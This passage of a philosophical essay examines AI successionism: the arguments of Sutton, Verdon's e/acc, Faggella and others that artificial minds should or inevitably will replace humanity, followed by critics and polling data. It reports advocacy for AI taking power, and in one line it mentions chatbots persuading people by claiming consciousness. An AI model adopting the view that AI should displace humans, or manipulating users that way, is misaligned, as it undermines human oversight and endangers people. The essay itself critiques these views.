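Earlier generations may have a claim too. In "Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past" (2020), Patrick Kaczmarek and SJ Beard argue that extinction could wrong someone even if everyone alive agreed to it. Many of our ancestors gave up comfort, and sometimes their lives, for posterity. Ending humanity would make those sacrifices less worthwhile.

Whether successors could honour this debt depends on what the sacrifices were for. Someone who died defending her village so that her grandchildren could live there would have found little comfort in artificial minds on another planet. An astronomer who spent forty years recording the positions of stars for later astronomers might have been content with any successor who used the records. Most people who made sacrifices for the future never imagined artificial minds, so we can only guess what they would have thought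 of them.

The debt also has limits. Some people fought so that their descendants could keep owning slaves, and nobody owes it to them to continue that cause. Even when the cause was good, later generations have their own lives to lead. A daughter may owe her parents gratitude for building up the family farm and still be free to sell it. Obligations to the past could therefore count against ending humanity carelessly or for a small gain, but they would probably not outweigh a very large benefit to others.

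### Becoming obsolete

People might dislike the idea of successors because it suggests that humans will have become useless. In *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence*, Danaher argues that this fear is less justified than it seems, and that we could even welcome obsolescence if we built a culture that made the most of it.

Danaher defines obsolescence as no longer being useful or used. Whether someone is obsolete depends on the goal and on who or what else can achieve it. Human computers, the people who used to do calculations for scientists and armies, became obsolete because machines got so much better at arithmetic, even though their own skills hadn't declined. People can also become obsolete by losing an ability or because society stops wanting what they do. Obsolescence is less disruptive if it happens slowly and the people affected can find other roles.

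He doubts that humans could become obsolete at everything. People keep inventing new purposes, and they value some activities for their own sake. Computers have long played chess better than any human, but people still study the game and enjoy playing in tournaments. Friendship and family life are similar. A machine might give better advice than your brother, but you visit him for more than advice.

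Cohen's statue helps explain why. A tool becomes obsolete when something else does its job better, but a statue isn't there to do a job. Anyone who says humans should make way because they are obsolete is treating humanity as a tool, and needs to say whose tool it is and what it is for.

Danaher's argument is about whether life can still be worth living, not whether people would keep the means to live it. Human chess players can still enjoy the game because they have food, homes and free time. If people became useless to whoever controlled the land and energy, as in the gradual disempowerment described earlier, their lives could still be full of value, but they might be unable to protect those lives.

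## Who welcomes artificial successors, and what the public thinks

Some people who expect AI to take power from humans look forward to it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch named their view successionism. Successionists think it would be acceptable or good for artificial minds to replace humanity, but they disagree about why. Some argue that the new minds would be better than us, others that they would be more successful, and others mainly that nobody can stop them.

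In the best-known exchange on the subject, in 2015, Larry Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism. According to Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026), Page thought people should let digital minds take over, and Musk disagreed. The story is second-hand and contains little argument. Under Singer's principle of equal interests, a digital mind could count as much as a person, but not more, so Page would need a further reason for letting digital minds take over, perhaps that they would be wiser or happier.

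### Richard Sutton's four steps

The computer scientist Richard Sutton won the Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error. In a 2023 talk he called succession to AI inevitable. He said that the machines might "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist, in remarks that Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes critically. He set out his reasoning in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Patel's *Richard Sutton*:

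1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps of Sutton's argument. But Sutton concludes only that power will pass to AI or AI-augmented humans, so humans might still exist afterwards. Chimpanzees lost power to humans long ago and still exist, though precariously.

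Sutton's first step also depends partly on what people choose. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he recommends "decentralized cooperation" in place of a common purpose. People who took this advice would help keep the first step true, while governments that agreed on strict limits for AI would make it less true. The fourth step is a claim about fitness in a loose sense, since it concerns who will win resources, not whether they will use them well.

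Sutton sometimes moves straight from inevitability to approval. In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, he writes that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced" with courage and pride. That doesn't follow, because inevitable events can be bad. The Sun, for example, will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. If we can't prevent something, we shouldn't waste effort trying, but we can still regret it, delay it or try to influence how it happens.

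Sutton told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly. People therefore have a lot to decide even if succession is certain. Suppose a good succession is worth 100 and a bad one nothing. If careful work raised the chance of a good one from 40 to 60 per cent, it would add 20 to the expected value of the future.

Sutton also welcomes artificial successors because understanding intelligence would fulfil an ambition that people have had for thousands of years. He divides the history of the universe into four stages, from dust and stars through planets and life to designed entities. Living things can copy themselves without understanding how they work, while designed minds could understand and deliberately improve themselves. Sutton thinks we should be proud to start this last stage. He says it feels like a choice whether we see AIs as our offspring or as strangers, and he thinks humanity's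 record is poor enough that we should be open to change.

Patel replied that kinship isn't enough, since the Nazis were human and we wouldn't want to hand the future to them. He also pointed out that Russians who wanted to get rid of the tsar had good reason to ask what would come next. He suggested giving AIs sound values, as parents try to do with children, without planning their whole lives. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, but agreed that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his main argument that succession is inevitable, because people could refuse a voluntary change.

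His confidence also varies by occasion. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports him saying that creating superintelligent agents would be an "unalloyed good". In Toronto he made a moral argument that doesn't rely on inevitability. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he said it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as mere slaves. That may be right if they are conscious, but freeing them wouldn't require giving them control of the world.

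### Effective accelerationism

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts online as Based Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. Its supporters want to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. Verdon calls it a "meta-religion" about faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, and has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", according to Vox.

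Verdon bases this on thermodynamics. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, quotes a passage in which Verdon cites the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter reorganises itself when energy flows through it. Verdon says the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and converts it into entropy. One goal of e/acc is to speed up this process.

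The exponential comes from a real result, the Crooks fluctuation theorem. Roughly, a process that produces entropy S, in units of Boltzmann's constant, is e^S times as likely as the same process running backwards. For S = 10, that is about 22,000 times. This helps explain why eggs break but don't reassemble. But the theorem compares a process with its own reverse, not one possible future with another. A growing forest and a forest fire are both practically irreversible, and physicists can't use the theorem alone to predict which will happen.

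Even if physics did favour intelligent machines, Verdon's argument would not show that they are good. Entropy makes roofs decay, for example, but people still have good reason to mend them. Julian Huxley's appeal to the direction of evolution has the same problem.

Many people who like e/acc may not want successors at all, and may instead expect fast progress to leave humans in charge. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media biography and invested in Verdon's company. But Andreessen wrote in his manifesto, which *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes, that people will always be the masters of technology.

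### Faggella's worthy successor

In *Richard Sutton*, an episode page for his podcast *The Trajectory*, AI market researcher Daniel Faggella says he wants to work out how to define and create a "worthy successor" to humanity. In *Joscha Bach*, he describes such successors as posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future". They would need to be more capable and intelligent than humans, but he also cares about what they could experience.

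In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Samuel, who attended for Vox, reports that he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame further and have kinds of bliss we can't imagine, we should let it.

This argument about value holds only if the successor is conscious and would live well, so anyone who accepts it should want strong evidence of both before handing anything over. The torch image also doesn't support extinction, because people can light a second torch without putting out the first. Faggella would need to add that humans would use up something the successors could use much better, or that humans can't stay in charge forever. He does think permanent human rule is unrealistic.

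Faggella's guests disagree about what makes a successor worthy. The astronomer Martin Rees would have humans step aside if the new minds were conscious, according to the episode title in Faggella's *Martin Rees*. The episode in Faggella's *Robin Hanson* is titled "A Successor Must be Adaptive". The two guests could easily disagree about the same machine, because Rees judges successors by whether they have experiences and Hanson by whether they can last.

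People at the symposium disagreed too. Some wanted to enhance humans, and others wanted descendants who would leave humanity behind. A biologist hoped that AI would work out how to merge with people, though he accepted that not everyone would make it through. A researcher from a major AI company said it was fine if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on. But a machine can learn from human writing without caring about anything people cared about, like the paperclip maker with its complete archive of human history.

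| | Unavoidable? | Fitter? | Better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page | Not reported | Not reported | Says only that preferring humans is a prejudice |
| Sutton | Yes, his main claim | Yes, because intelligence brings power | Often says so, but admits there could be bad outcomes |
| Verdon | Strongly favoured by physics | Yes, because they would capture more energy | Infers it from the direction of physics |
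| Faggella | Thinks human rule can't last | Wants them to be more capable | Yes, if they have richer and more valuable experiences |

Nobody knows how many people hold these views. Samuel says that they are no longer fringe and that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium. Those who attended did not necessarily agree with the views, and one speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool. Outside such circles, Nina Panickssery writes in *Why I am not a successionist*, her impression is that many people in AI safety would also choose a sufficiently good AI successor over human descendants.

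Most public arguments about AI are not about this choice. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, and the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun thinks the risks are manageable and Roman Yampolskiy thinks lasting control is impossible, but both treat human extinction as unacceptable. Better evidence could narrow their disagreement, but it might not change the mind of a successionist who expects extinction and approves of it.

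### Humanist and religious critics

Samuel replies to the successionists that "we're valuable to us", which is close to Bernard Williams's view that value is always value to someone. She recalls a Jewish teaching that everyone should carry two slips of paper, one reading "I am but dust and ashes" and the other "The world was created for me". She thinks successionists have forgotten the second. They could reply that conscious machines would be valuable to themselves too. But if Williams was right that there is no cosmic scale of importance, her point still counts against Sutton's appeal to the point of view of the universe.

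Samuel is also dissatisfied with humanists who want to keep people exactly as they are, a position the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls a naive version of humanism. Farming reshaped our jaws, and algorithms are reshaping our attention, so "human" has never been a fixed category. Samuel wants a humanism with criteria for which changes people should accept. This aim is reasonable but difficult, because anyone who allows gradual change has to explain when it becomes replacement.

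In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Pope Leo XIV writes of a "pressing duty to remain profoundly human" in the age of AI. Samuel groups the encyclical with the view that we should use technology to cure disease but not to augment the species. In Catholic teaching, people have dignity because God made them in his image, not because they are the most capable minds. A machine would therefore not gain that dignity by being cleverer or happier, and people would not lose theirs. On this view, being more capable does not make a machine more deserving, but someone who doesn't believe in God will need another basis for human dignity.

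Some critics see successionism as a kind of religion. On a podcast hosted by Sean Illing, Samuel discussed how it borrows old ideas about salvation and transcendence. Verdon's talk of faith makes the comparison easy, but resembling a religion doesn't make successionism false.

Others connect it to a wider loss of confidence in humanity. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) traces one kind of accelerationism to a crisis in humanism, whose followers made human agency the foundation of philosophy and have trouble saying what is left for humans once machines do everything better. *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, in The New Atlantis, describes the critic Adam Kirsch's view that a "revolt against humanity" unites radical environmentalists with transhumanists. Ćirković's *The penalty of Adams* (2026) rejects this pairing as a false symmetry. Wanting people to live longer and think better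 is indeed very different from wanting them gone, although people of each kind attended Faggella's symposium.

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) take a middle position in *Human Extinction and AI*. They argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them. But if something like an incurable virus were about to wipe people out, they think it might be useful to have an artificial successor that could preserve and hand down that value. Someone can therefore prepare a successor as a precaution without being a successionist.

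### Explaining the view by its appeal

Kulveit asks why successionism might spread, leaving aside whether it is true. People who build AI usually know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they also want to think of themselves as good. They may feel sad about becoming obsolete, dread extinction and fear ending up on the wrong side of history. A story in which AI is humanity's worthy heir removes all of these discomforts, because it casts the builders as heroes and the feared outcome as a happy ending. Kulveit adds that AIs can now spread such ideas too, since some chatbot characters win people over by claiming to be conscious.

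He expects the pressure to be greatest among people who work closest to advanced AI. Researchers could test this by comparing the views of staff at AI companies with those of similar engineers elsewhere. But staff at AI companies might also be more successionist because they know more about AI, or because successionists apply for those jobs.

The explanation wouldn't show that successionism is false, and Kulveit doesn't claim that it would. Opponents of AI can also take comfort in seeing themselves as heroes saving the world from a terrible mistake, and that alone wouldn't discredit their belief either. Learning that a belief is comforting is a reason to check the arguments for it again.

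In an appendix, Kulveit adds his own argument that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be good, then act as if they had shown that the forms we are likely to get will be good. He also thinks humanity could become much wiser, individually and collectively, and should do so before making an irreversible choice. Since most people want their children to inherit the future, he expects successionists could get their way only by force or trickery.

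### How bad people think extinction would be

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British universities. They adapted Parfit's comparison of wars, asking people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone. Participants thought humanity should prevent extinction, but only about a quarter agreed with Parfit that the difference between the second and third outcomes is greater than the difference between the first and second.

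People would answer this way if they mostly counted deaths, since going from no deaths to 80 per cent is four times as large a step as going from 80 per cent to 100. The share who found extinction uniquely bad rose to just under half when the researchers drew attention away from human victims, either by asking about an animal species or by describing a catastrophe that made people infertile without killing them. It also rose when they prompted people to think about the long-term consequences, and reached about three-quarters when survival would lead to a utopian future.

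The infertility case is the closest to peaceful replacement, although nobody takes over from humanity in it. It suggests that many people do see a loss in the end of humanity beyond the deaths involved, even if they don't think of it at first. The utopia result could support the successionist view, because people who care about a wonderful future might accept one without humans. But they might equally care about it only because humans would be there to enjoy it.

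### What recent polls found

Americans are uneasy about AI, but not always in ways that bear on successors. In a July 2026 survey, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 64.4 per cent at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not. A further question found that 59.4 per cent agreed that it will cross boundaries that people should not cross, and 65.9 per cent agreed that it will let humanity push beyond its current limits. The last two shares add up to about 125 per cent, so at least a quarter of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

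When YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 American adults that spring, 23 per cent trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, and 64 per cent trusted it not much or not at all. But in August, 46 per cent expressed confidence in AI to act in the public interest, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). The overall figure had barely changed since late 2024, although Democrats had fallen from 56 to 44 per cent and Republicans had risen from 45 to 56. Because the parties switched places within two years, these answers are unlikely to reflect settled views about the moral standing of machines.

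Many people also expect disaster but give it little priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters polled thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent of those polled named AI as one of their two top issues. The title's "don't care" is too harsh, because someone can care about extinction and still feel that rent is more urgent, or that their vote won't affect AI.

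Poll results also depend on how questions are worded. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, found that two-thirds of adults thought advanced AI was likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it "without proper safeguards". The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and the phrase invites agreement. PsyPost's *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* summarises another study, in which most participants disagreed with the statement "I worry that AI will take over the world". Both results can be true, because people who expect harm may not expect a takeover, or may expect one but not worry about it every day.

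None of these questions described conscious, happy successors and asked whether people would want them to replace humanity. Someone who distrusts today's chatbots might feel differently about a mind like those of the uploaded friends and relatives in earlier examples. A better survey would vary whether the successors were conscious, what ties they had to humans and whether people had agreed to the change, to see which details altered the answers.

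Even that survey would not show what people would value on reflection, which also counts under the value-relative standard. Schubert and colleagues changed many answers with a few sentences, so first reactions may poorly predict what people would think after a month of discussion. These respondents were also all human and mostly American.

Polls are more directly useful for deciding whether people consent. If Sutton is right that change should be voluntary, what people want now matters, even if their reasons are confused. If a patient refuses an operation because of a silly rumour about the hospital, the surgeon can try to correct the rumour, but can't operate on the grounds that a better-informed patient would have agreed.
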